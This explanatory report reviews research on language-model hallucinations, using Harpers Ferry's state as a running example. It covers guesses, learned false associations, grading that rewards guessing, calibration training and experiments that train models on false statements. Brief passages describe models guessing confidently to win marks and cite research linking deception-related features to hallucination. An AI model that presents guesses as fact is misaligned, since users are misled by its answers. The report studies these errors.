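# Hallucinations as learned false associations in language models

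## Wrong answers that a model has learned rather than guessed

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its answers read fluently whether or not they are true, and people usually call the false ones hallucinations. These errors have different causes. Sometimes the model has learned too little to answer reliably, so it guesses, and the guess is likely to change if someone asks again. In other cases, training has linked two things that do not belong together, and the model assigns high probability to the same wrong answer every time.

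The town of Harpers Ferry shows how such a link could form from true statements alone. Virginia's General Assembly established the town in 1763, according to the National Park Service's *Harpers Ferry by the Numbers*. It was still in Virginia when the abolitionist John Brown raided the federal armory there in 1859. During the Civil War, Jefferson County, where the town lies, voted on 28 May 1863 to join West Virginia, which became a state on 20 June. Virginia sued to get the county back, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1871, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

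Writers can correctly place John Brown's raid at "Harpers Ferry, Virginia", because the town was then in Virginia. The phrase also appears in more recent work. The document catalogue *Harpers Ferry* lists a 1981 history of armory houses at "Harper's Ferry, Virginia, 1798-1884" alongside a study of a college in "Harpers Ferry, West Virginia". A model trained on the older pairing often enough might answer "Virginia" when someone asks where the town is today. This is an illustration, not a reported experimental result, and any given model may well get the question right.

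### From a question to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long; common words tend to be single tokens. Given a question, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It adds that token to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Suppose that "Virginia" and "West" are single tokens. Once the model has written "West", "Virginia" is almost certain to follow, so its answer about which state Harpers Ferry is in depends on whether it picks "West" or "Virginia" first.

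Sampling means making that choice at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely pieces. If z_i is the score of piece i and T is the temperature, the piece's probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all pieces j. At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely pieces, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one, producing what is called the greedy answer.

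Lowering the temperature can make a model repeat the same answer much more often. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives "Virginia" 80% and "West" 20% at temperature 1, the split becomes 94 to 6 at 0.5. The chance that fifteen samples in a row are all "Virginia" then rises from about 4% to about 40%. A claim that a model "always" gives some answer therefore means little without the temperature.

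A language model stores what it learns in its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, the model predicts the next word-piece in a passage, and the training procedure changes the weights slightly so that they would have predicted the actual next piece better. After trillions of pieces, the predictions are good. Each change depends on which piece came next, not on whether the passage is true. Training on a newspaper report from 1859 raises the probability of "Virginia" after "Harpers Ferry" in the same way that training on a current road atlas raises the probability of "West Virginia".

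Here, a fact counts as stored in the weights if the model can produce it without a source that contains the answer. There is no separate record to look up, so one way to test for storage is by the model's behaviour. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models a Wikipedia passage that broke off just before the fact and collected eight completions at temperature 1. In a variant, they replaced the passage's last sentence with a direct question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either version were right. For Harpers Ferry, the passage would be an article on the town, cut off before it names the state. The test is meant for true facts, but it could also be used on a false association by counting how often the model answers "Virginia".

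The model also computes hidden states as it processes a question. A hidden state is a list of numbers, and each layer produces one for each word-piece of the input. The model uses the final layer's numbers to score candidates for the next piece. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on hidden states to predict whether an answer is true. Probes are most interesting when the wording of an answer gives no sign of whether it is true.

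Probes and other error detectors assign each answer a suspicion score. Researchers usually evaluate them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1. If a detector scores two wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers at 0.6 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

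### Guesses, learned false associations and slips

In this hypothetical example, we ask each of three models "In which state is Harpers Ferry?" ten times at temperature 1, then reword the question as "What state is the town of Harpers Ferry part of?" and ask it ten more times. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of error | Ten samples, original wording | Ten samples, other wording |
|---|---|---|
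| Guess | Virginia 4, Maryland 3, West Virginia 2, Pennsylvania 1 | Maryland 4, Virginia 3, Pennsylvania 2, West Virginia 1 |
| Learned false association | Virginia 10 | Virginia 10 |
| Slip | Virginia 10 | West Virginia 10 |

A guess is a wrong answer that a model gives when it has no stable knowledge of the fact, so the answer varies between samples and the model may sometimes give the right one instead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes how researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, who studies hallucinations, and got three different wrong titles. They also asked for his birthday and got three wrong dates.

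*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, extends this account to false answers in general. Training rewards correct guesses and does not punish incorrect ones, so the model guesses, much as a pupil might write "John Smith" for a name he never learned. On this view, the model still registers that its guess is probably wrong. This fits the dissertation titles well, but not a model that answers "Virginia" all twenty times. If training has driven the probability of "Virginia" close to one, the model may not register that the answer is likely to be wrong.

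A model that keeps answering "Virginia" would have learned a false association, which is a wrong link between two entities (particular people, places, organisations or things) or between an entity and an attribute. The link is stored in the model's weights strongly enough to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly.

In a slip, the right answer is in the weights and the model gives it when someone asks another way. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested three small open models for slips. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the prompt. The models still got 4 to 12% of these questions wrong when the new prompt only asked for factual and precise answers and gave one worked example, and 11 to 24% wrong when it contained three false question-and-answer pairs. Llama-3.1-8B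 changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, and Mistral-7B changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Some of the 4 to 12% is probably noise, since a model that answers a question correctly six times can still get it wrong on the seventh.

Slips are also easier to correct. Adding an instruction to be factual despite any faults in the surrounding text corrected between 9 and 51% of them, depending on the model and prompt, but at most about 3% of the errors on questions where the model had never given the right answer. This second group includes both guesses and learned false associations, because Simhi and colleagues sorted errors by whether the model ever gave the right answer, not by whether its wrong answers agreed with each other.

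Much larger models show the same gap between storing a fact and recalling it. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro stored 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts without working through intermediate steps. The standard for recall was strict. A model had to answer each of four questions correctly more often than not, and two of the questions reversed the fact, for instance asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages but recalled only 63.3% of those it had stored, compared with 84.6% for the most-visited pages.

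Rewording alone made no significant difference in these tests, while reversing the question usually did. This need not contradict Simhi and colleagues, because an average can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. A strong model's wrong answer about an obscure fact may well be a slip, so anyone looking for learned false associations has to rule that out first.

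A self-consistent error is a sign of a learned false association, but well short of proof. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define such an error as a wrong greedy answer that keeps the same meaning across every random sample; they drew fifteen samples at temperature 0.5. The imaginary model with the slip would meet that definition on the original wording. A model with a stock answer might meet it too. If a model names Virginia for every small eastern town it cannot place, it will repeat that answer for Harpers Ferry without having learned anything about the town. Asking about a few other towns would expose the habit. Tan and colleagues leave the causes of self-consistent errors open, but suggest widespread misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training.

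### Two nearly opposite meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) make the distinction between arbitrary and consistent errors central to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They reserve "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. In their example, a model was asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D.

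Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers, from consistent errors caused by erroneous training data, such as common misconceptions. They also distinguish them from lies in pursuit of a reward and from systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. All of these can look alike to a user, but Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to group them together. Their own detector, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, so it does little to detect errors that never vary.

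"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" concludes that arbitrary errors, or confabulations, make up a principal share of wrong answers, but the argument is indirect. Semantic entropy, which is designed to detect arbitrary errors, predicted wrong answers better than a classifier trained on hidden states, which could in principle detect errors of any kind. However, a mediocre classifier would have produced the same result. The experimenters also used models that are now old (LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral) and withheld the reference passages partly to induce confabulations.

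Their boundary also fits the Harpers Ferry example poorly. They attribute consistent factual errors to erroneous data, but this example involves a truthful report of the 1859 raid. Learned false associations therefore include more than errors copied from mistaken text.

Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, later co-wrote another that uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a confident error that no rewording, change of instruction or sampling setting turns into a correct answer. The persistent answer "Virginia" is a confabulation under this definition but not under the 2024 one. The sotorasib error meets only the 2024 definition. Because some samples contain the right answer, Kim and colleagues would class it as a "semantic illusion", their term for what this report calls a slip.

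Confabulations in the 2026 sense don't have to repeat a single answer, though. The chatbot's three wrong birthdays would count if no rewording of the question ever produced the true date. A result about these confabulations therefore applies to both learned false associations and guesses that no rewording corrects, while a result about confabulations in the 2024 sense applies only to guesses.

### How training text can teach a false link

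A model can learn a false association from its training text in three ways. The text may state the falsehood, it may be true but out of date or out of context, or it may be true but contain some pairings far more often than others.

The most obvious way for a model to learn a wrong answer is from false statements in its training data. *Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's account of the same name, starts from the premise that a training corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". A travel page that puts present-day Harpers Ferry in Virginia would be one such error. A single page probably has little effect, but a mistake that thousands of people repeat is more serious.

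A sentence that was correct in its original time or setting can be wrong as an answer to a different question. A reporter covering the raid on Harpers Ferry in 1859 would have placed the town in Virginia, while careful reference works now write "Virginia (now West Virginia)". Without its date, the 1859 report still links "Harpers Ferry" with "Virginia", which is the wrong answer to a question about where the town is today.

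Some documents are hard to classify as either false or dated. In February 1866, more than two years after the transfer, the US Senate printed a petition against it from the "citizens of Jefferson county, Virginia", reproduced in *Controversy Over the Inclusion of Berkeley and Jefferson Counties*. Virginia had withdrawn its consent to the transfer two months earlier, and the Supreme Court did not rule for another five years. The petitioners were taking a side in an unresolved dispute when they named Virginia as their state, and a historian would have to decide how to classify that claim. In next-word training, the petition is one more passage that associates Jefferson County with Virginia.

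Training text that covers some topics more than others can mislead a model even if every sentence is true and current, because the model can learn an association from how often two things are mentioned together. Suppose most passages that mention Harpers Ferry are about John Brown's raid, and so also mention Virginia's governor, militia and courts. The town's co-occurrence with Virginia, meaning how often the two appear in the same documents, would then be high even if no passage said the town is in Virginia today. Every passage that contains "West Virginia" also contains the word "Virginia", so counting words can never rank West Virginia above Virginia.

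Some of these routes are harder to fix than others. A fact-checker could find the faulty travel page and remove it. Removing the reports of 1859 would remove accurate history from the training text along with the misleading pairing. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in text that is merely uneven.

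## What learning theory says about errors from training

A language model trained on text with no false sentences would probably still get some facts wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors, proves a version of this claim. Nature accepted a version of the paper in 2026 under a new title that emphasizes grading, according to Georgia Tech's *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

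The proof concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text before its developer tunes it to be a useful assistant. The goal of pretraining is to match the whole distribution of text, including text the model has not seen. A model could avoid all factual errors by replying "I don't know" to everything or by reciting documents from an error-free training set, but it would not match that distribution.

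### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and his co-authors compare writing with judging. In a test they call Is-It-Valid, half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test. If a question has E possible wrong answers, the model accepts an answer when it gives that answer a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. The main theorem then links the two error rates:

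error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

V is the number of acceptable answers, including "I don't know" where that is allowed. If V and E vary between questions, the formula uses the largest V and the smallest E. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers it accepts and those answers' share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down.

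The factor of 2 comes from the way the test is built. Each wrongly accepted falsehood makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. Wrongly rejected truths also lead to errors. A calibrated model gives the rejected answers as much total probability as the training text does. The true answers among them have a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

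The theorem's minimum can be very close to a model's actual error rate, as in the case of birthdays. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so it rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, so its error rate on the test is one half. With V = 1 and δ = 0, the theorem gives a minimum writing error of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

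### Facts seen exactly once

Nobody can work out a person's birthday from other facts. For arbitrary facts like this, a model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's records are of species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about one in five. Similarly, facts that appear once in the training text indicate how many facts are missing from it.

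Suppose the training text has 100 million statements of birthdays. Twenty million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, and the other 80 million are about two million better-known people. The once-seen share is 20%, because it is a share of statements, even though 91% of the people appear only once. The full theorem subtracts some error terms:

error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

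Here N is the number of training examples, and the result holds with at least 99% probability. With 100 million examples, E = 364 and δ = 0, the subtractions are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, leaving a minimum error rate of 18%. With a million examples and the same once-seen share, the minimum would be under 8%, and with ten thousand it would be below zero and so meaningless. The paper also describes a calibrated learner whose error rate in the 100-million case would be at most about 20.1%, so the minimum for that case cannot be raised much.

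That learner memorises every birthday in the training text, including those that appear only once, so it makes mistakes only about people whose birthdays are missing. It guesses their birthdays by picking one of the 365 dates at random, and the theorem doesn't require any other kind of error.

The theory therefore has little bearing on confident errors about well-known entities. Harpers Ferry appears in many documents, so a learner could memorise its state. The theorem allows a model to get that state right every time or wrong every time, because it only sets a minimum for the average error rate over all questions.

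The general formula can give a minimum of zero even for a frequent learned error. Suppose the possible answers are the fifty states, the right answer is West Virginia, and a model gives Virginia 95% and West Virginia 5%. Both are above the cut-off of 1/49, so the model accepts the right answer and one of the 49 wrong ones. Its error rate on the test is 1/98. Since δ is zero here, the theorem gives a minimum writing error of 2 × 1/98 − 1/49, which is zero, although the model is wrong 95% of the time.

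### Poor models and copied errors

Two other parts of the paper come closer to describing learned errors. One concerns models that fit the facts badly. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the two words before it. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model's probabilities for "her mind" and "his mind" don't change from one prompt to the other. If the two prompts are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time.

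The distribution of those errors across prompts depends on the training text. If the text had equal numbers of men and women, the model would be wrong about half the time on each prompt. If men outnumbered women nine to one, it would write "his mind" nine times out of ten, even after "She". It would then be wrong 90% of the time on the "She" prompt and 10% of the time on the "He" prompt, which still averages to a half. The minimum average error rate is therefore the same whether the model picks evenly between the two answers or gives the same one nearly every time.

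Modern models take in the whole question, so they don't have this limitation. The paper also counts a model as poor if it could have represented the facts but did not learn to do so in training. Its example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and found one. This error reflects a weak skill rather than a false link between two entities.

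The other part is "garbage in, garbage out", the paper's term for errors that models copy from their training text. Kalai and his co-authors discuss it in one short paragraph and prove no theorem about it. Their proofs assume that the training text contains no errors, because they reason that errors in the text would only lead the model to make more.

If 60% of the relevant passages placed Harpers Ferry in Virginia, a model that matched its training text perfectly would answer "Virginia" 60% of the time at temperature 1. It would be well calibrated as a predictor of text but usually wrong about the town. For it to answer "Virginia" almost every time, nearly all the passages would have to place the town there, or something else, such as a low temperature or later tuning, would have to sharpen the probabilities. According to the paper, tuning can also reduce some errors copied from training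 text, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

True but outdated text fits better under another of the paper's headings, distribution shift, where the questions people ask differ from the text the model learned from. We need a separate theory for text that is true but uneven.

### Guessing for marks

If pretraining produces guesses, later tuning could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" instead. This has only partly worked, which the paper attributes to grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that the paper reviews grade this way.

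OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone. But more than half of the newer model's answers were also wrong, so abstaining more often still left many errors. The percentages don't show whether those errors were guesses or learned.

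Scott Alexander states the guessing account plainly in an essay on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a pupil who slept through history class and has to write about the cotton gin. The pupil might credit it to Thomas Edison, date it to 1910 and say it made gin cheaper. Most people would be too embarrassed to hand this in for a one-in-a-million chance of a mark, but embarrassment doesn't stop a model from guessing. Alexander argues that models register what they are doing, citing research in which features related to deception activate while a model hallucinates.

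Pretraining does penalize wrong guesses, so the school analogy is inaccurate on this point. Alexander writes that training doesn't punish them, but a reader replied on Astral Codex Ten that a model loses more the less probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the text continues with "West Virginia", a model that gave "West" 50% loses 0.69, and one that gave it 5% loses 3.0. Alexander is right that pretraining produces guesses, because spreading probability over many names is still the best strategy for an unknown name. But the penalty for unjustified confidence is large, so a 95% probability for "Virginia" is likely to survive only if similar passages usually do say "Virginia", or if the model fits them badly.

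Alexander's replies to readers also show a gap in the account. An earlier draft had a second explanation, based on patients who produce false memories, but he came to see it as a red herring and wrote that he had no good sense of how training would encourage such errors. A learned false association resembles a false memory more than it resembles the cotton gin essay, because the model assigns it a high probability.

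### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and his co-authors propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in a test's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model gives its answer a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to (q − t)/(1 − t). This is positive only when q is above t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise say "I don't know".

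The table compares a guess that a model gives a 40% chance of being right with a learned false association that it gives 95%. The expected scores use the model's own probabilities.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score, 40% guess | Expected score, 95% false association | Actual score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.90 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | 0.80 | −3 |
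| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 | 0.50 | −9 |
| 0.96 | 24 | −14.00 | −0.25 | −24 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers deter guesses but not false beliefs. At t = 0.75, the model abstains instead of guessing, but it still answers "Virginia" because its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80. The answer is wrong, so the model loses 3 points. Only a threshold above 0.95 would stop it, and that would also suppress every correct answer that the model holds with 95% confidence.

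### Could training lower the confidence?

A natural response is to apply the penalty during training as well as in tests, since a model that kept losing points on confident wrong answers could learn to be less confident. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to state a confidence p with each answer. In one version, a right answer scored 2p − p² and a wrong one scored −p². A model does best under this rule by stating its true chance of being right. A model that always gave the wrong answer "Virginia" would score −0.90 each time it stated 95%, and zero if it stated 0%.

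Wu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, yet its calibration error on SimpleQA was about as low as those of the much larger Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, even though its answers were far less accurate. Calibration therefore seems to transfer between subjects to some extent.

They were less successful when they put the threshold in the prompt, as the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold was. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the training method, which rescaled the scores within each group of attempts at a question. If a group contained only two different scores, a penalty of 9 had the same effect as a penalty of 1. They removed the rescaling and gradually damped the largest penalties. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their small model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%,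 and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. At a threshold of 0.9, however, nearly a fifth of its answers were still wrong, about twice what the target allows.

Training can make a model state less confidence in its wrong answers without making it better at telling them from right ones. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training cut the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.5 from 92.2% to 4.0% on 500 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts. Accuracy stayed at about 36%. A model that stated a confidence of 0.36 for every answer would have reduced that share to zero without distinguishing any right answer from a wrong one.

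Calibration is a property of groups of answers. If a model is perfectly calibrated and gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, about 50 of them will be wrong, and those 50 could all be learned false associations. Training could lower the model's confidence in only the wrong answers if some internal signal differed between them and the correct ones, and if there were enough questions with known answers to teach the model to use that signal.

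Such a signal may not always exist. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) studied a model that must score claims as true or false with limited memory. The facts are random, and all of them appear in training. They proved that the most efficient solution gives the same high score to every fact and to some false claims. With b bits of memory per fact, 1 in 2^b false claims gets this score. At 5 bits that is 1 in 32, or about 11 of the 364 wrong birthdays for each person. No threshold can remove these false claims without also removing the facts.

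Guo and Li found a similar overlap in small networks that they trained on 15,145 random strings of letters, and again when they fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on real book numbers. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the minimum share of false claims a model accepts depends on the share of facts it recognises. With 5 bits of memory per fact, a model that recognises every fact must accept at least 1 in 32 false claims. If it recognises only half the facts, the minimum falls to 1 in 4,096. The paper also shows that learning general rules competes with storing facts for the same memory.

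Limited memory explains confident errors about obscure facts, such as book numbers, better than it explains an error about Harpers Ferry, whose state is often mentioned in text. If the false link comes from the text, a trainer could include the Harpers Ferry question in calibration training and penalise the answer "Virginia". But someone would first have to know that the model gets this question wrong, and the trainer could then teach it the right answer instead.

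## Training on false or conflicting statements

The theory in OpenAI's paper covers training text without errors. Real text often contains both a fact and a false version of it, and the theory doesn't predict which one a model will prefer. Researchers have studied this by controlling how often each version appears in the training text. In their experiments, models usually prefer the false version once it clearly outnumbers the true one, provided that the false statements agree with each other.

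### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the errors were random, so a wrong solution to 3(2x + 5) − 4x might end in 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

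To see which solution a model preferred, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-writing program could have produced for a problem, 12 on average for the random errors, and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the listed wrong solutions)

where P is the probability that the model gives to a whole solution. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give 0.5 to the correct solution, 0.5 to the wrong one it had seen, and nothing to the others. Its share would be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or exactly 50%. If it had learned only that half the solutions are wrong, it might spread the second 0.5 over all 12 wrong solutions, but the sum and the share would stay the same. A share above 50% therefore means that the model prefers the correct solution by more than its frequency explains. A share below 50% is harder to interpret, because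 a model that can't do the arithmetic also scores low.

The usual test compares the correct solution with one wrong solution and counts how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. This overstates the model's preference for truth when its errors vary. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over 12 wrong solutions. Each wrong solution gets about 4%, so the correct one is more probable in every comparison even though the model is wrong half the time.

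| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: share | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Consistent rule: share | Consistent rule: share, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a 59.0% share against random errors, nine points above the baseline. In the pair test, the same model scored 37 points above the baseline. The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred falsehoods. A 3.5-million-parameter model that Krestnikov trained on similar problems without errors still gave over a third of the probability to wrong answers it had never seen.

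The correct solution had no advantage against the consistent rule at any size. Its share was 43.5 to 48.8%, below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average and shorter strings tend to get more probability. The same contrast appeared in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters tested on new problems, where the correct solution's share was 55 to 57% against random errors and 49 to 51% against a consistent rule.

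An earlier version of the paper argued that models favour truth because true answers are easier to compress. Its main evidence was that the correct solution won 47% of pairs when there was one false rule and 79% when there were two, chosen at random. But the correct solution's share was about 48% in both cases, so the increase came entirely from splitting the errors between two forms. Krestnikov has withdrawn the argument.

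Predictability seems to matter more. In another experiment, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, a pattern that a model could learn. The correct solution's share fell to about 44%. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular wrong answer in the text, so the models may only have become less sure of the arithmetic. In one unexplained exception, a single false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct, and the correct solution kept a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters.

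Although splitting distorts the pair test, it also changes the answers people see. When false statements disagree with each other, a model's greedy answer can be correct even if they outnumber the true ones. Suppose 40% of passages place Harpers Ferry in West Virginia and 10% place it in each of six other states. A model that matched those frequencies would give West Virginia as its greedy answer. If the other 60% all named Virginia, it would answer "Virginia". In Krestnikov's tests of greedy answers, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on errors that followed a consistent rule.

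The models preferred a consistent falsehood more often when it was repeated more. They preferred the false solution on 72% of problems when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and on 90% when 80% did. Random errors had less effect. When there were four random errors for every correct solution, correct solutions made up a fifth of the text but kept a 36% share of the models' preferences.

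### Swapped countries and people with two biographies

A correct solution in mathematics follows from rules that also solve other problems. Nobody can derive which state Harpers Ferry is in from such rules, so the truth may have less of an advantage in facts about entities. Krestnikov's closest test of this used 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. Half of the training text was unchanged, and in the other half a program replaced each name with another throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, the models preferred the true version in only 45.9 to 48.7% of pairs.

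Each paragraph had only one false version, so splitting could not inflate the result. The false paragraphs were about 28 characters longer on average, which may have affected it. The swap is also unusually thorough. Tokyo is still the capital of Japan in the altered text, and the other names change with it, so a paragraph contains few clues to the error. But an article that wrongly placed Harpers Ferry in Virginia would probably still mention West Virginian counties and roads.

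Krestnikov also replaced each name with a random one of the same type, and the models then preferred the true paragraph about 70% of the time. This result does not show whether the models prefer truth, because so many random versions are possible that any particular one is very improbable, and a model that only matched frequencies would choose the true paragraph nearly every time.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied conflicting statements about individual people. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people and continued training four existing models on them. Half of the people had two biographies that differed only in the person's university or employer, and the other half had one biography each. The researchers also trained a comparison version of each model without the second biographies.

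Each model gave the two versions of a fact about equally often, giving the answer from the second biography for 486 to 503 of the 1,000 people. This is close to what Krestnikov's results would predict for two equally common, consistent statements. But a model can still give the same answer every time for any one person. At temperature zero, a model that assigns one university a 51% probability and the other 49% will always name the first.

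To find where the conflict appears, Pham and colleagues read each layer's hidden state as if it were the final one, which shows the next word the model would predict at that layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the predictions of both the conflicted model and the comparison model narrowed until about layer 40. After that, the comparison model's predictions kept narrowing, while the conflicted model's probability spread over competing answers. The other three models also showed the conflict in their last few layers. The method is less reliable in early layers, so it could have missed signs of conflict there.

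The researchers then tried to switch the models' answers from one biography to the other. They replaced the output of a single late attention layer, a part of the model that moves information between words, with the corresponding output from the comparison model. This switched 21 to 67% of the answers, depending on the model. In another method, they picked the 30 attention heads (the separate units within these layers) that contributed most to the other answer and amplified them fivefold. This switched 84 to 99% of the answers.

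The two conflicting facts seem to have partly separate pathways, and the stronger signal determines the answer. No small set of attention heads was found that settled conflicts for everyone. Interventions that strengthen one answer can't be used to determine which is true, because someone has to choose which answer to strengthen.

Answers were harder to change when the conflicting statements were about real people and events. Replacing one layer's output switched only 14 to 43% of these answers. Pham and colleagues suggest this is because the models had already been trained on many mentions of these people and events, in text that the researchers didn't control. They also found fewer attention heads that supported only one of the two answers.

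### How much false text it takes

When a trained model is trained further on a false statement, that statement competes with associations the model has already learned. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on passages about 52 well-established facts. Some passages gave the right answer and others gave a plausible wrong one, such as that hockey players hit a rubber "ball" instead of a puck.

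When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. This share rose to 27 to 33% when half the passages were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. The models' answers often stayed stable for long periods and then switched rapidly. Whatever the share of false passages, another quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version, so about 40% of answers were still right when half the passages were false.

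Churina and colleagues conclude that the false answers replaced the true ones without making the models less certain. Their measure of uncertainty is too coarse to settle this. A model that answered "puck" half the time and "ball" the other half would never count as ambiguous, although its answers would vary as if it were guessing.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested how wording affects a model's answer. They further trained two small Qwen models on text containing 465 true statements of each country's capital. For eleven countries, they added false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They did this three times, with different false capitals each time, for a total of 33 cases per model.

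With 500 false statements per country, slightly more than the true ones, both models preferred the false capital in 18 of the 33 cases. They preferred it in all five of Tian and Rizoiu's wordings in only 10 cases, so many of these preferences depended on the wording. With 1,000 false statements per country, about two-thirds of the total, the models preferred the false capital in all 33 cases and in every wording. By this measure, they had learned false associations even though their training data also included hundreds of true statements per country.

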